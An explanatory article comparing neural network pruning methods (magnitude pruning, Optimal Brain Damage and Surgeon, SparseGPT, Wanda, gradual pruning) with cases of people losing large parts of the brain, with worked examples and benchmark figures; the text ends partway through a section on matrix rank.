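# Neural network pruning as an analogy for losing large parts of a brain

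## What is being compared, and what does the analogy claim?

Neural network pruning means deleting parts of a trained artificial neural network, the kind of program behind modern language models and image classifiers. Engineers do it mainly to cut costs, as the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab explains in *Do Neural Networks Really Need to Be So Big?* (2021). They can often remove a large share of a network's connections before it gets much worse at its task.

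Some medical cases look similar. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Many of these children still develop full cognitive abilities, though some have lasting trouble with movement, sensation or language, as Grens reports in *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks*. Other people have lived fairly ordinary lives although scans show fluid where much of the brain should be.

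Some writers explain these cases by comparison with trained neural networks, suggesting that the brain may also have more connections than it needs. Evaluating this idea requires some terms from both fields.

### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of small computing units arranged in layers. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, gives an example of a unit with three inputs. The unit multiplies each input by a weight (a number that sets the strength of that connection), adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function that converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a constant of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87 and the output is 0.70.

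Deleting a weight means setting it to zero. Deleting the 0.9 weight lowers this unit's output to 0.69, while deleting the 0.3 weight lowers it to 0.67. The largest weight therefore affects the output least, because the input it multiplies is only 0.1. If that input were 1, the 0.9 weight would matter far more than either of the others. How much a weight matters depends on the data passing through it, so anyone who wants to prune a network has to estimate this.

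A whole layer does the same sum for many units at once. Put the weights in a grid, or matrix, with one row for each unit and one column for each input, and the layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, W the matrix of weights, b the list of constants, f the curve and h the list of outputs. Deleting a single weight blanks one entry of W. Deleting a unit takes out a whole row, along with the matching column in the next layer's matrix. The curve f looks like a detail but the network needs it: without it, two layers in a row would amount to one matrix multiplied by another, which is just a third matrix, and extra layers would add nothing.

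The weights get their values through training. Each training example has a right answer, and a number called the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. For a classifier or a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. It is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this over many examples. Retraining after pruning applies the same procedure to the remaining weights.

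Researchers who prune language models usually report the damage as a rise in perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define the perplexity of a model on a text of N words as

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. This equals the exponential of the average loss per word. Their toy example is a language with three words, all of them colours. A model that gives each colour an equal chance has a perplexity of 3. A model that expects "red" 80% of the time, and each of the others 10%, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Lower is better. They also warn that an improvement in perplexity does not guarantee an improvement on a real task. The same caution applies in the other direction: a pruned model whose perplexity has barely moved may still have lost an ability that the test text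 seldom calls for.

### Neurons, synapses and tissue

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and they pass signals to one another at synapses. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so a synapse is roughly the counterpart of a weight in a neural network. The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet. Its grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and, between them, a dense tangle of fine branches where most of the synapses lie. According to *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses*, this tangle takes up the largest share of the cortex's volume. The white matter beneath the cortex consists of long fibres that connect distant areas.

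"How much brain" a person has can therefore mean volume, number of neurons or number of synapses, and the three do not move together.

The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion figure to a study of four male brains and found that four brains support only a range of roughly 73 to 99 billion for the average. A second study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025) defends the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.

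The list of brain weights is the more useful part of Goriely's article for the analogy. The lightest of the five women's brains weighed about 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed about 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a rule, but they show that one brain can be more than a quarter lighter than another and contain more neurons. The brain also shrinks with age, although current evidence suggests that the cortex loses very few neurons. The mismatch between brain size and neuron count is even larger across species. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, which is about three times the size of a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, leaving only about 6 billion elsewhere.

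Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain differ by a factor of ten. *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) gives 100 trillion, and *Sparsity through evolutionary pruning prevents neuronal networks from overfitting* (2019) gives about a thousand trillion. Even at the higher figure, and assuming that no two synapses join the same pair of neurons, only about one in seven million of the possible connections exists. In the layer described above, by contrast, every input connects to every unit before pruning.

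### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the analogy runs like this:

1. A trained artificial network has weights to spare.
2. The brain is a trained network.
3. So the brain has tissue to spare.
4. So a person can lose much of it and still function.

The clearest version of the analogy is in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics. Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain's cavities that compresses tissue and can destroy it. The British paediatrician John Lorber described patients who had very little visible brain but normal or even high intelligence, and other people based large claims on his reports. The novelist and former biologist Peter Watts wondered whether the right wiring could make a fragment of a brain act like the whole. According to Neuroskeptic's *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, the biochemist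 Donald Forsdyke went further and suggested that if such a brain holds as much information as a normal one, memory might be stored in some unknown subatomic form, or even outside the body.

Gwern uses deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to make it less mysterious that a brain can keep working after losing large parts. Engineers can prune a trained network by removing parts of it, or train a smaller network to imitate it, and get one a fraction of the size that performs slightly worse. Nobody concludes from this that the network's knowledge was stored somewhere else. So continuing to work after a large loss is not, by itself, evidence for an exotic explanation.

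Gwern is just as firm that size matters. When researchers vary the size of a network and hold the rest constant, performance rises quite regularly with size. In Gwern's account, a small network trained from scratch performs worse than the pruned one, so the large network was needed to reach that performance. Brain tissue also uses more energy than most tissue in the body, so if a twentieth of it did the job equally well, natural selection should have trimmed the rest long ago. Gwern adds that if hydrocephalus unlocked hidden capacity, people with the condition should be strikingly common among elite scientists, yet few notable people have it. This last point is weaker because it rests on a look through Wikipedia.

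Gwern concludes only that surplus capacity is one part of an explanation that also includes the brain's ability to reorganise, especially when damage comes on slowly, and the possibility that the patients lost fewer neurons than their scans suggest. This is enough to answer Forsdyke, whose argument depends on the cases having no ordinary explanation. It doesn't show that surplus connections are the reason any particular patient is doing well, though people who repeat the analogy tend to make this stronger claim instead.

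### Reasoning in the other direction

The essay on hydrocephalus tries to explain how people survive massive brain loss. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern instead treats their survival as a clue that brains are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable connections than their tasks require. The essay compares GPT-3, a 2020 language model with about 0.1 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights), with a very loose estimate of 100 trillion for the brain. Many results in neuroscience suggest that each of the brain's connections is equivalent to thousands of artificial parameters, which would leave GPT-3 with less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity. Gwern doubts that GPT-3's knowledge and abilities are that limited and finds a thousandth more plausible, but that figure seems to imply that brains use their capacity very wastefully.

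Engineers also reason from brain to machine. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, start from the claim that living networks maintain steady performance even after catastrophic injuries, such as the loss of large parts of the cortex. They then look for ways to give artificial networks the same resilience, including a method that adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for deleted ones. The works they cite for the opening claim include the 1980 *Science* article that made Lorber's patients famous and a 1957 paper by Scoville and Milner whose title begins "Loss of recent memory", which seems a poor fit for a claim about steady performance. Their mathematics does not depend on these citations. But it would be circular to use Lorber's patients as a reason to expect resilience in networks and then use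 resilient networks as a reason to believe the stories about those patients, because this counts the same few anecdotes twice.

A third group of writers compares pruning to normal brain development. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022) describes pruning as inspired by the brain's removal of extra synapses between infancy and adulthood, with weights corresponding to synapses. The infant brain does have about twice as many synapses as the adult brain. But synaptic pruning is part of normal growth, so we can infer little from it about what happens when a child loses a hemisphere. The shared term also overstates the link to biology, since Jurafsky and Martin's chapter notes that modern neural networks for language no longer draw on their early biological inspirations.

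Some people reject the comparison outright. Mind Matters (2022), an outlet that doubts whether anyone knows how the mind relates to the brain, calls redundancy "just hand-waving" and points out that a computer also has redundancy, yet stops working if you cut it in half with a chainsaw. The objection has some merit, because the word "redundancy" explains nothing until someone can say which parts are redundant and how the remaining parts compensate for their loss. Artificial networks are useful here because an experimenter can delete any part and measure what happens, which no one can do to a person.

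### Where the steps can fail

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Whether a trained network has weights to spare depends on the task being measured and on which weights are removed. *Neuroplasticity in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, warns that a poor choice of what to delete can hurt performance. Researchers in these studies also usually retrain the networks before reporting results.

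The brain is a trained network only in a loose sense. It learns throughout life, its wiring is already sparse, and no one has shown that it adjusts its synapses by anything like gradient descent. Gwern, who relies on the comparison, calls artificial parameters "absurdly simplified caricatures" of biological neurons.

Spare weights also do not translate directly into spare tissue. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* estimates that a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 660 million synapses. A lesion destroys all of them, important or not, along with cell bodies and blood vessels. A surplus across the whole brain also need not mean a surplus in each part of it. According to *Brain architecture* (2008), Parkinson's disease becomes apparent only after more than half the cells in the responsible region have died, yet elsewhere the removal of a few elements can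 disable a function; in those cases, the role of the lost part matters more than its size.

The word "function" is also ambiguous. A person may hold a job and score in the normal range on an IQ test and still be unable to use one hand properly. People may disagree about whether that counts as functioning well.

"Losing part of a brain" also covers several kinds of loss. Fluid can press a brain thin over many years without killing many neurons. It can also destroy white matter while most of the grey matter survives, which is how Neuroskeptic reads the scans that Forsdyke relies on. A surgeon removes or disconnects a hemisphere in a single operation, usually after seizures have damaged it. A stroke takes only hours to destroy the tissue that the blocked vessel supplied, in a brain that may be seventy years old. Babies with hydranencephaly have lost nearly all of their cerebral hemispheres before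 birth, and they remain profoundly disabled. Parkinson's disease slowly kills one population of cells. In a healthy child, trillions of synapses disappear while most of their neurons survive, and of all these losses, this is the most similar to setting scattered weights to zero in a neural network.

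## How are weights pruned, and how many can go before performance falls?

Experiments support the first step of the analogy, that a trained artificial network has weights to spare, but the number varies enormously depending on how engineers choose which weights to remove. Deleting a badly chosen third of the weights can ruin a large language model. If engineers choose better and do some retraining between cuts, a model can still work fairly well with 50% of its weights removed and keep a small part of its ability with 90% removed.

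### Choosing by size and by effect

Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, sorts the weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest. This often works because a weight near zero usually adds little to a unit's sum, but the rule ignores the inputs. In the textbook unit described earlier, it would delete the 0.2 weight and keep the 0.9 weight, even though the 0.9 weight affects the output least.

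In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by how much the loss would rise without them. (Despite the title, the paper has no neurology in it.) Testing each deletion separately would take far too long, so they predicted the result with calculus. If each weight i changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by roughly

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

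where gᵢ is the slope of the loss as weight i changes, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, meaning how quickly that slope itself changes. The last sum runs over pairs of different weights, and hᵢⱼ measures how far the effect of changing one depends on the other.

Most of this drops out after some simplification. Training ends near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the slopes are about zero, so the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the interactions between weights. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, which leaves

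predicted rise in loss = ½ × h × w²

Deleting a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 raises the loss by an estimated 0.0125. Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 raises it by 0.05, four times as much, although the weight is a fifth the size.

The full procedure is to train the network, compute the curvatures, delete some of the weights with the smallest predicted effect on the loss, retrain, and repeat. Le Cun and colleagues tried it on a network of about 2,600 adjustable weights that read handwritten postal-code digits. The formula predicted the rise in loss well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because interactions between weights, which the formula ignores, began to matter. With retraining they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, and performance hardly changed. Deleting the smallest weights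 first did clearly worse than deleting by predicted effect on the loss, and deleting at random did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

### Adjusting the weights that remain

The neglected interactions are those that let one weight compensate for the loss of another. Suppose two inputs to a unit always carry the same value x, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5, so the unit receives 0.3x + 0.5x = 0.8x. Removing the 0.3 weight leaves only 0.5x, but raising the other weight to 0.8 restores the total to 0.8x for every x, and the network loses nothing. Either weight can be removed this way, but not both, because the remaining weight then carries the whole signal. Someone who tested the weights one at a time, allowing this adjustment each time, would wrongly conclude that both could be removed.

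Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, built this kind of adjustment into the rule itself. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole table H of curvatures and interactions. Deleting weight q then costs

w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and [H⁻¹]_qq is the entry for weight q on its diagonal. At the same time every other weight changes by

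δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

which is the best possible compensation as long as the loss is shaped like a simple bowl. If H has no interactions in it, the cost shrinks to Optimal Brain Damage's ½hw². With two identical inputs H has no exact inverse, and Hassibi and Stork get round this by adding a tiny constant to its diagonal. The formulas then give a cost of almost zero for the 0.3 weight and add 0.3 to the surviving one, as the arithmetic above requires.

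Hassibi and Stork tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on a network with nine weights that had learned "exclusive or", a task where the right output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Three pruning rules, including theirs, each picked a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the task without retraining, and no amount of retraining fixed the other two. Hassibi and Stork concluded that it is "simply wishful thinking" to expect further training to repair many wrong deletions. This is a harsh test because a nine-weight network has almost no spare weights, but a weaker form of the same effect appears in language models with billions of weights. On three small logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy.

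### Rules that scale to language models

The table of interactions, H, has one entry for every pair of weights. LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 6.5 billion prunable weights, so its H would have about 4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, got round this by setting aside the loss of the whole network and treating each layer as its own problem. They run some sample text through the model, record the inputs that reach a layer, and look for a sparser version of the layer that gives nearly the same outputs. If X holds the recorded inputs, W the original weights and Ŵ the pruned and adjusted ones, they try to minimise

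‖WX − ŴX‖²

Optimal Brain Surgeon's formulas are exact for this error. The table H also becomes XXᵀ, which has one row for each input to the layer instead of one for each weight in the model.

Each unit loses a different set of weights, so strictly each needs its own inverse. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the inputs in a fixed order and, after each deletion, adjusting only the weights that come later. All the units can then share one series of inverses. This compensates less fully for the deleted weights, but it let Frantar and Alistarh prune models of about 175 billion weights on a single graphics processor in under four and a half hours. At 50–60% sparsity, the perplexity of OPT-175B, an openly available model, barely rose. Magnitude pruning preserved the same model's accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and beyond 30% its accuracy collapsed.

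Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point to a likely reason for the collapse. In language models with more than about six billion weights, a few of the values passing between layers are around 100 times larger than the rest, and the model depends on them. A small weight that multiplies one of these huge values can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight as

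score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the weight's input across the sample text: square the input at every token (a word or piece of a word), add up the squares, and take the square root. Within each unit, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others exactly as they were.

Take a unit with two weights, 0.4 and 0.9, and a sample text of two tokens. The first weight's input is 3 for the first token and 4 for the second, so its overall size is √(9 + 16) = 5. The second weight's input is 0.6 and then 0.8, so its size is 1. The unit's outputs for the two tokens are 1.74 and 2.32. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.4, and the outputs fall to 0.54 and 0.72. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, which gives the 0.4 weight a score of 2.0 and the 0.9 weight a score of 0.9. It therefore deletes the 0.9 weight, and the outputs fall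 only to 1.2 and 1.6. Each score here equals the size of the change in the unit's output when that weight alone is removed.

SparseGPT could do better still by raising the surviving weight from 0.4 to 0.58. The second input in this sample is always a fifth of the first, so this change restores the outputs of 1.74 and 2.32 exactly. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if interactions between inputs are ignored. Wanda therefore differs from SparseGPT in roughly the same way that Optimal Brain Damage differs from Optimal Brain Surgeon.

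Ignoring interactions between weights made almost no difference on seven standard tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 50% sparsity, Wanda, which ignores the interactions, and the method that accounts for them both lowered the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from 59.7% to 56.2%, while magnitude pruning lowered it to 51.1%. In the largest LLaMA-2, with 70 billion weights, Wanda at the same sparsity left accuracy at 67.0%, against 67.1% for the unpruned model. On harder tests, ignoring the interactions reduces performance substantially.

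### Nine weights in ten: the image networks

Much of pruning's reputation comes from image classifiers. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues cut AlexNet, the winner of a 2012 image-recognition contest, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million. Its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. They also cut VGG-16, a larger network, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error fell slightly.

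The AlexNet experiments used magnitude pruning, a crude rule, and their success depended heavily on retraining. Without retraining, about half of the network's weights could be removed before accuracy fell. One round of pruning and retraining raised that to four in five, and repeated rounds raised it to eight in nine. A little beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply. Retraining worked better when the surviving weights kept their values than when they were reinitialized. It took 173 hours, compared with 75 for AlexNet's original training.

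### Language models at the same sparsity

In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give some of the most complete recent figures on pruning language models. They tested magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and their own gradual method on LLaMA-2-7B.

The gradual method deletes weights in up to 32 stages. It scores each weight by its size times the average steepness of the loss with respect to that weight. Optimal Brain Damage leaves the slope out because, at the end of training, the upward and downward slopes on different pieces of text cancel to about zero. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ignore the signs before averaging, so the slopes don't cancel. At 90% sparsity, their score gives a perplexity of 20.98 (lower is better), compared with 33.22 when the signs are ignored only after averaging and 32.64 when the score is the weight's size alone.

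Gradual pruning includes retraining at most 80 million of the surviving weights, or about 1% of the original model, between stages. The table shows perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text and the average accuracy of the gradually pruned model on seven standard tests.

| Sparsity | Gradual, with retraining | Average test accuracy (gradual) | SparseGPT | Wanda | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
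| 0% | 5.47 | 60.2% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 50% | 6.66 | – | 7.00 | 6.92 | 16.00 |
| 60% | 7.69 | – | 10.20 | 10.79 | 1,920 |
| 70% | 10.99 | 49.2% | 27.77 | 77.08 | about 50,000 |
| 80% | 14.17 | 44.5% | 119.4 | 2,226 | about 110,000 |
| 90% | 20.98 | 38.8% | 1,369 | 6,477 | about 48,000 |

A perplexity of 5.47 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among five or six tokens. At 90% sparsity, even the best method leaves it choosing among 21. The three older methods make all their deletions at once and do no retraining. At 50% sparsity, all of them except magnitude pruning give results similar to the gradual method's, but at higher sparsity all three get much worse. A perplexity of 48,000 is worse than guessing at random, because LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 possible tokens to choose from.

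The accuracy column understates the damage from pruning, because a model with no ability left still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The Wanda model at 90% sparsity has a perplexity of 6,477 but averages 32.6%. At 70% sparsity, the gradually pruned model keeps about 60% of the original model's lead over that score, and at 90% it keeps less than a quarter.

At 50% sparsity, Randrianantenaina and colleagues report test accuracy only for two stricter kinds of pruning. Deleting exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can use to run faster, gives an average accuracy of 53.7%. Deleting four of every eight is less restrictive and gives 55.3%, about five points below the unpruned model. Both figures are consistent with the 56.2% that Sun and colleagues found without restricting which weights could be deleted. LLaMA-2-7B can therefore lose half its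 weights with a modest but real drop in accuracy.

Retraining after a one-step cut repairs much of the damage, but not all. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights with Wanda and then retrained all the remaining weights, perplexity fell from 6,477 to 31.27. The gradual method reached 20.98 with the same amount of retraining text. At 99% sparsity the gap was far wider, with a perplexity of 195.75 for the one-step cut and 46.13 for the gradual method. These results fit a weaker form of Hassibi and Stork's warning, that retraining cannot fully make up for a bad choice of which weights to keep.

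Another experiment tested the effect of pruning gradually, separately from the rest of the method. Deleting 90% of the weights in a single cut, with the same scoring rule and the same amount of retraining, gave a perplexity of 34.17 (lower is better). Four cuts gave 22.04, and 32 cuts gave 20.98. With four cuts, the schedule takes the model to roughly 52%, 79%, 89% and 90% sparsity, so the later steps are smaller. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. The first half of the weights could be removed at once, however. At 50% sparsity, one cut did as well as many, and a run that went straight to 50% before continuing gradually to 90% did slightly better than one that pruned gradually from the full model.

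This part of the pruning evidence is the most relevant to slow damage in a brain, but the match is loose. In the experiment, a rule selects every weight that is removed, and the remaining weights adjust during training on 67 million tokens of text.

The spare weights are also spread unevenly through the model. When 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights are pruned by comparing them all together, one matrix near the input keeps 42% of its weights and another near the output keeps only 0.1%. But pruning the same share of every matrix gave almost the same perplexity, 20.88. Networks can apparently perform about equally well with quite different sets of remaining weights.

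### Why the 90% figure fits older image networks

Han and colleagues deleted nine in ten of AlexNet's weights, but this depended on the network's unusual design. About 59 million of its 61 million weights were in the last three layers, where every input connects to every unit. Most of the deleted weights came from the two largest of these layers, which could lose 91% of their weights. The convolutional layers, which apply a small set of weights repeatedly across the image, were much harder to prune. The first kept 84% of its weights and the others kept between 35% and 38%.

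Oversized layers only partly explain why networks tolerate pruning, since later image networks have less of this excess and can still be pruned heavily. ResNet-50, a classifier with about 25 million weights and only one small fully connected layer, lost about four percentage points of accuracy in one careful study when 90% of its weights were removed. Frantar and Alistarh consider that level of pruning easy to achieve on ResNet-50 with the best methods.

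Retraining also helps explain why AlexNet tolerated more pruning than language models do. Han and colleagues retrained AlexNet for more than twice its original training time and could use all 1.2 million training images. Equivalent retraining is rarely affordable for a language model. The 67 million tokens in the gradual experiments are a tiny fraction of LLaMA-2-7B's original training text, and SparseGPT and Wanda do no retraining. Language models might tolerate 90% pruning better after years of further training, but there is little reason to pay for that.

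How many weights can go also depends on the task. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model must handle nearly anything people write. Even among image tasks, harder ones leave less room for pruning. The same research group that pruned ResNet-50 found that at 90% sparsity, a network with ten categories changed its usual answer on about 2% of test images, compared with about 10% for a network with a thousand categories. The group suspects that the easier task left enough weights to spare. If so, a deletion that is harmless for one task can be serious for another.

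The two fields also measure damage differently. Accuracy changes only when the network's top answer changes, while perplexity worsens whenever the network becomes less confident in the right answer, so a language model can look worse because its measure is more sensitive. That can't be the main explanation, though, since the test accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B also falls by 21 points at 90% sparsity. Larger models lose less performance at moderate sparsity, but at 90% the perplexity of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 still rises from 3.32 to 11.69, about the same proportional rise as in the 7-billion-weight model.

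### What an average score hides

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) also examined which images a pruned ResNet-50 got wrong. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity to separate the effects of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, but unevenly. Accuracy in 637 of the 1,000 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the categories that got worse lost far more than the others gained. The networks' most common answer also changed for 5,136 test images, just over 10% of the total.

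At 30% sparsity, 68 of the 1,000 categories passed the 5% threshold for statistical significance, hardly more than the 50 or so expected by chance. Pruning at that level changed the usual answer on 1,819 images, fewer than the 2,019 changed by storing an unpruned network's weights less precisely. Light pruning of this network may therefore do no selective damage, but the damage is clear at higher sparsity, with 170 affected categories at 50% and 372 at 70%.

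The affected images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images also more often showed several objects, or had a wrong or inadequate label. Some of the pruned networks' apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to give the expected label for an image that had a bad label or more than one reasonable answer, but they did lose some ability to make fine distinctions.

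Rare categories are also vulnerable to pruning, and in medicine these can be the important ones. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray collection, the most common category, "no finding", has 44,625 training images, while the rarest, air trapped in the middle of the chest, has 88. For each category, they recorded the sparsity at which its score first dropped by a fifth. Common categories generally reached that point at higher sparsity than rare ones under all four pruning methods, though the strength of the pattern varied.

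The overall results followed a familiar pattern. Magnitude pruning without retraining preserved performance well at moderate sparsity, but performance collapsed when more weights were removed. Performance declined most gradually under a method that scores weights by their size and gradient and trains the network afterwards. Because only the second method included further training, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of weights.

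As language models are pruned, they lose accuracy on hard questions sooner than on easy ones. Randrianantenaina and colleagues report separate scores for an easy and a challenging set of school science questions. With 70% of its weights pruned, LLaMA-2-7B kept about 72% of its lead over a collapsed model on the easy set but only about 40% on the challenging set. With 90% pruned, it kept over a third of its lead on the easy set and none on the challenging set.

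Perplexity can barely change even when a pruned model loses factual knowledge. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that performance on knowledge-heavy questions in *LLM-KICK*, a set of tests for compressed language models, dropped sharply at only 25–30% sparsity, while perplexity hardly changed. Models pruned with methods that must delete a fixed number of weights in each small group lost more than 97% of their accuracy on some factual questions and still had reasonable perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin's caution about perplexity would lead one to expect this kind of hidden loss.

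Pruning can substantially lower a newer model's scores on hard tests. *SpenseGPT* (2026) compares several pruning methods on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba released in 2025. The experiments delete half the weights in the layers that process each token separately but none of the attention weights, which carry information between tokens, so they remove less than half of the whole model. Even so, one method, SparseGPT, lowered the average score on four demanding tests from 71.7 to 60.3. Scores fell from 60.2 to 43.1 on writing computer programs, from 65.5 to 53.7 on graduate-level science questions, and from 75.6 to 68.9 on competition mathematics. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so its smaller drop amounts to two problems on average.

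Wanda did far worse, with its average falling to 19.0 and its score on competition mathematics dropping from 75.6 to 6.7. A second recent model, Seed-OSS-36B, showed the same gap between the two methods. On the easier tests that Sun and colleagues used, Wanda and SparseGPT had looked equally good at 50% sparsity. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights and Wanda doesn't, so the adjustment probably accounts for much of the difference, and multiple-choice tests on older models were too easy to reveal it.

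The experiments on Qwen3-32B also count against the idea that large models can lose half their weights without harm. Even at a sparsity of only 25% in the same layers, the method proposed in *SpenseGPT* lowered the model's scores by four or five points on average. Pruning may be harmless at 20%. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), GPT-4o judged a model's mathematical reasoning slightly better after Wanda had pruned a fifth of its weights. The marks rose from 2.50 to 2.63 under one limit on the length of the reasoning and from 2.23 to 2.30 under a longer one. However, GPT-4o was marking the quality of the reasoning, which can look good and still lead to a wrong answer.

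Long chains of reasoning seem especially fragile. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller model of the same family, scores 87.6% unpruned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Its score falls to 28.1% at 70% sparsity and to nearly zero beyond that. At 70% the model still writes tidy arithmetic but leaves out a step of the problem. At 95% it repeats pieces of the question instead of solving it.

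Errors that compound across steps could produce a fall of this size. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 97.4% of the time, it solves about 88% of problems. If the reliability of each step drops to 77.5%, it solves 28%. A test made of single steps would show only the more moderate decline from 97.4% to 77.5%. This calculation is only an illustration, because word problems don't all take five steps and an error in one step may make errors in the next more likely.

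In the same experiments, the model's recall of facts declined more gradually than its reasoning. This seems at odds with *LLM-KICK*, where performance on factual questions fell sharply at 25–30% sparsity. The two sets of tests used different models, pruning methods and questions, and nobody has yet settled which ability generally declines first. Pruning's effect on instruction following is just as unclear. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* cites earlier work in which pruning improved it, but in the *SpenseGPT* experiments, SparseGPT lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 85.5 to 75.4.

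## How does removing weights differ from removing rank?

The pruning described so far deletes individual weights scattered through a matrix. Brain damage rarely works this way, because a neuron that dies loses all its synapses. The closest operation on an artificial network is deleting whole units. Networks tolerate this much less well than losing the same number of scattered weights, and rank helps explain why.

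### Rank and singular values

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass from its input to its output. Suppose two units, A and B, receive the same two inputs. A has weights of 1 and 2, and B has weights of 2 and 4. B's total is always twice A's, so B adds no information and the matrix has rank 1. Inputs of (2, 0) and (0, 1) both give A a total of 2 and B a total of 4, so a later layer that reads only these units receives the same signal in both cases. If B's weights were 2 and 5 instead, the matrix would have rank 2, and the two totals would determine both inputs.

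Rank is only a count. The singular value decomposition also shows how strongly a matrix passes each direction. It rewrites any matrix W as

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The matrix maps each input direction vᵢ to an output direction uᵢ, stretching or shrinking the signal by a factor of σᵢ, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values run from largest to smallest, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero.

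Suppose A has weights 2 and 1, and B has weights 1 and 2. Inputs of (1, 1) give totals of (3, 3), so the matrix triples anything in that direction. Inputs of (1, −1) give totals of (1, −1), so the matrix leaves that direction unchanged. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1. Dropping the term with the smaller singular value leaves a rank-1 matrix with 1.5 in every position. It still turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), but turns (1, −1) into (0, 0).

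No other matrix of rank 1 is closer to the original. This is a case of the Eckart–Young theorem, which Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, write as

min ‖W − W′‖² = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

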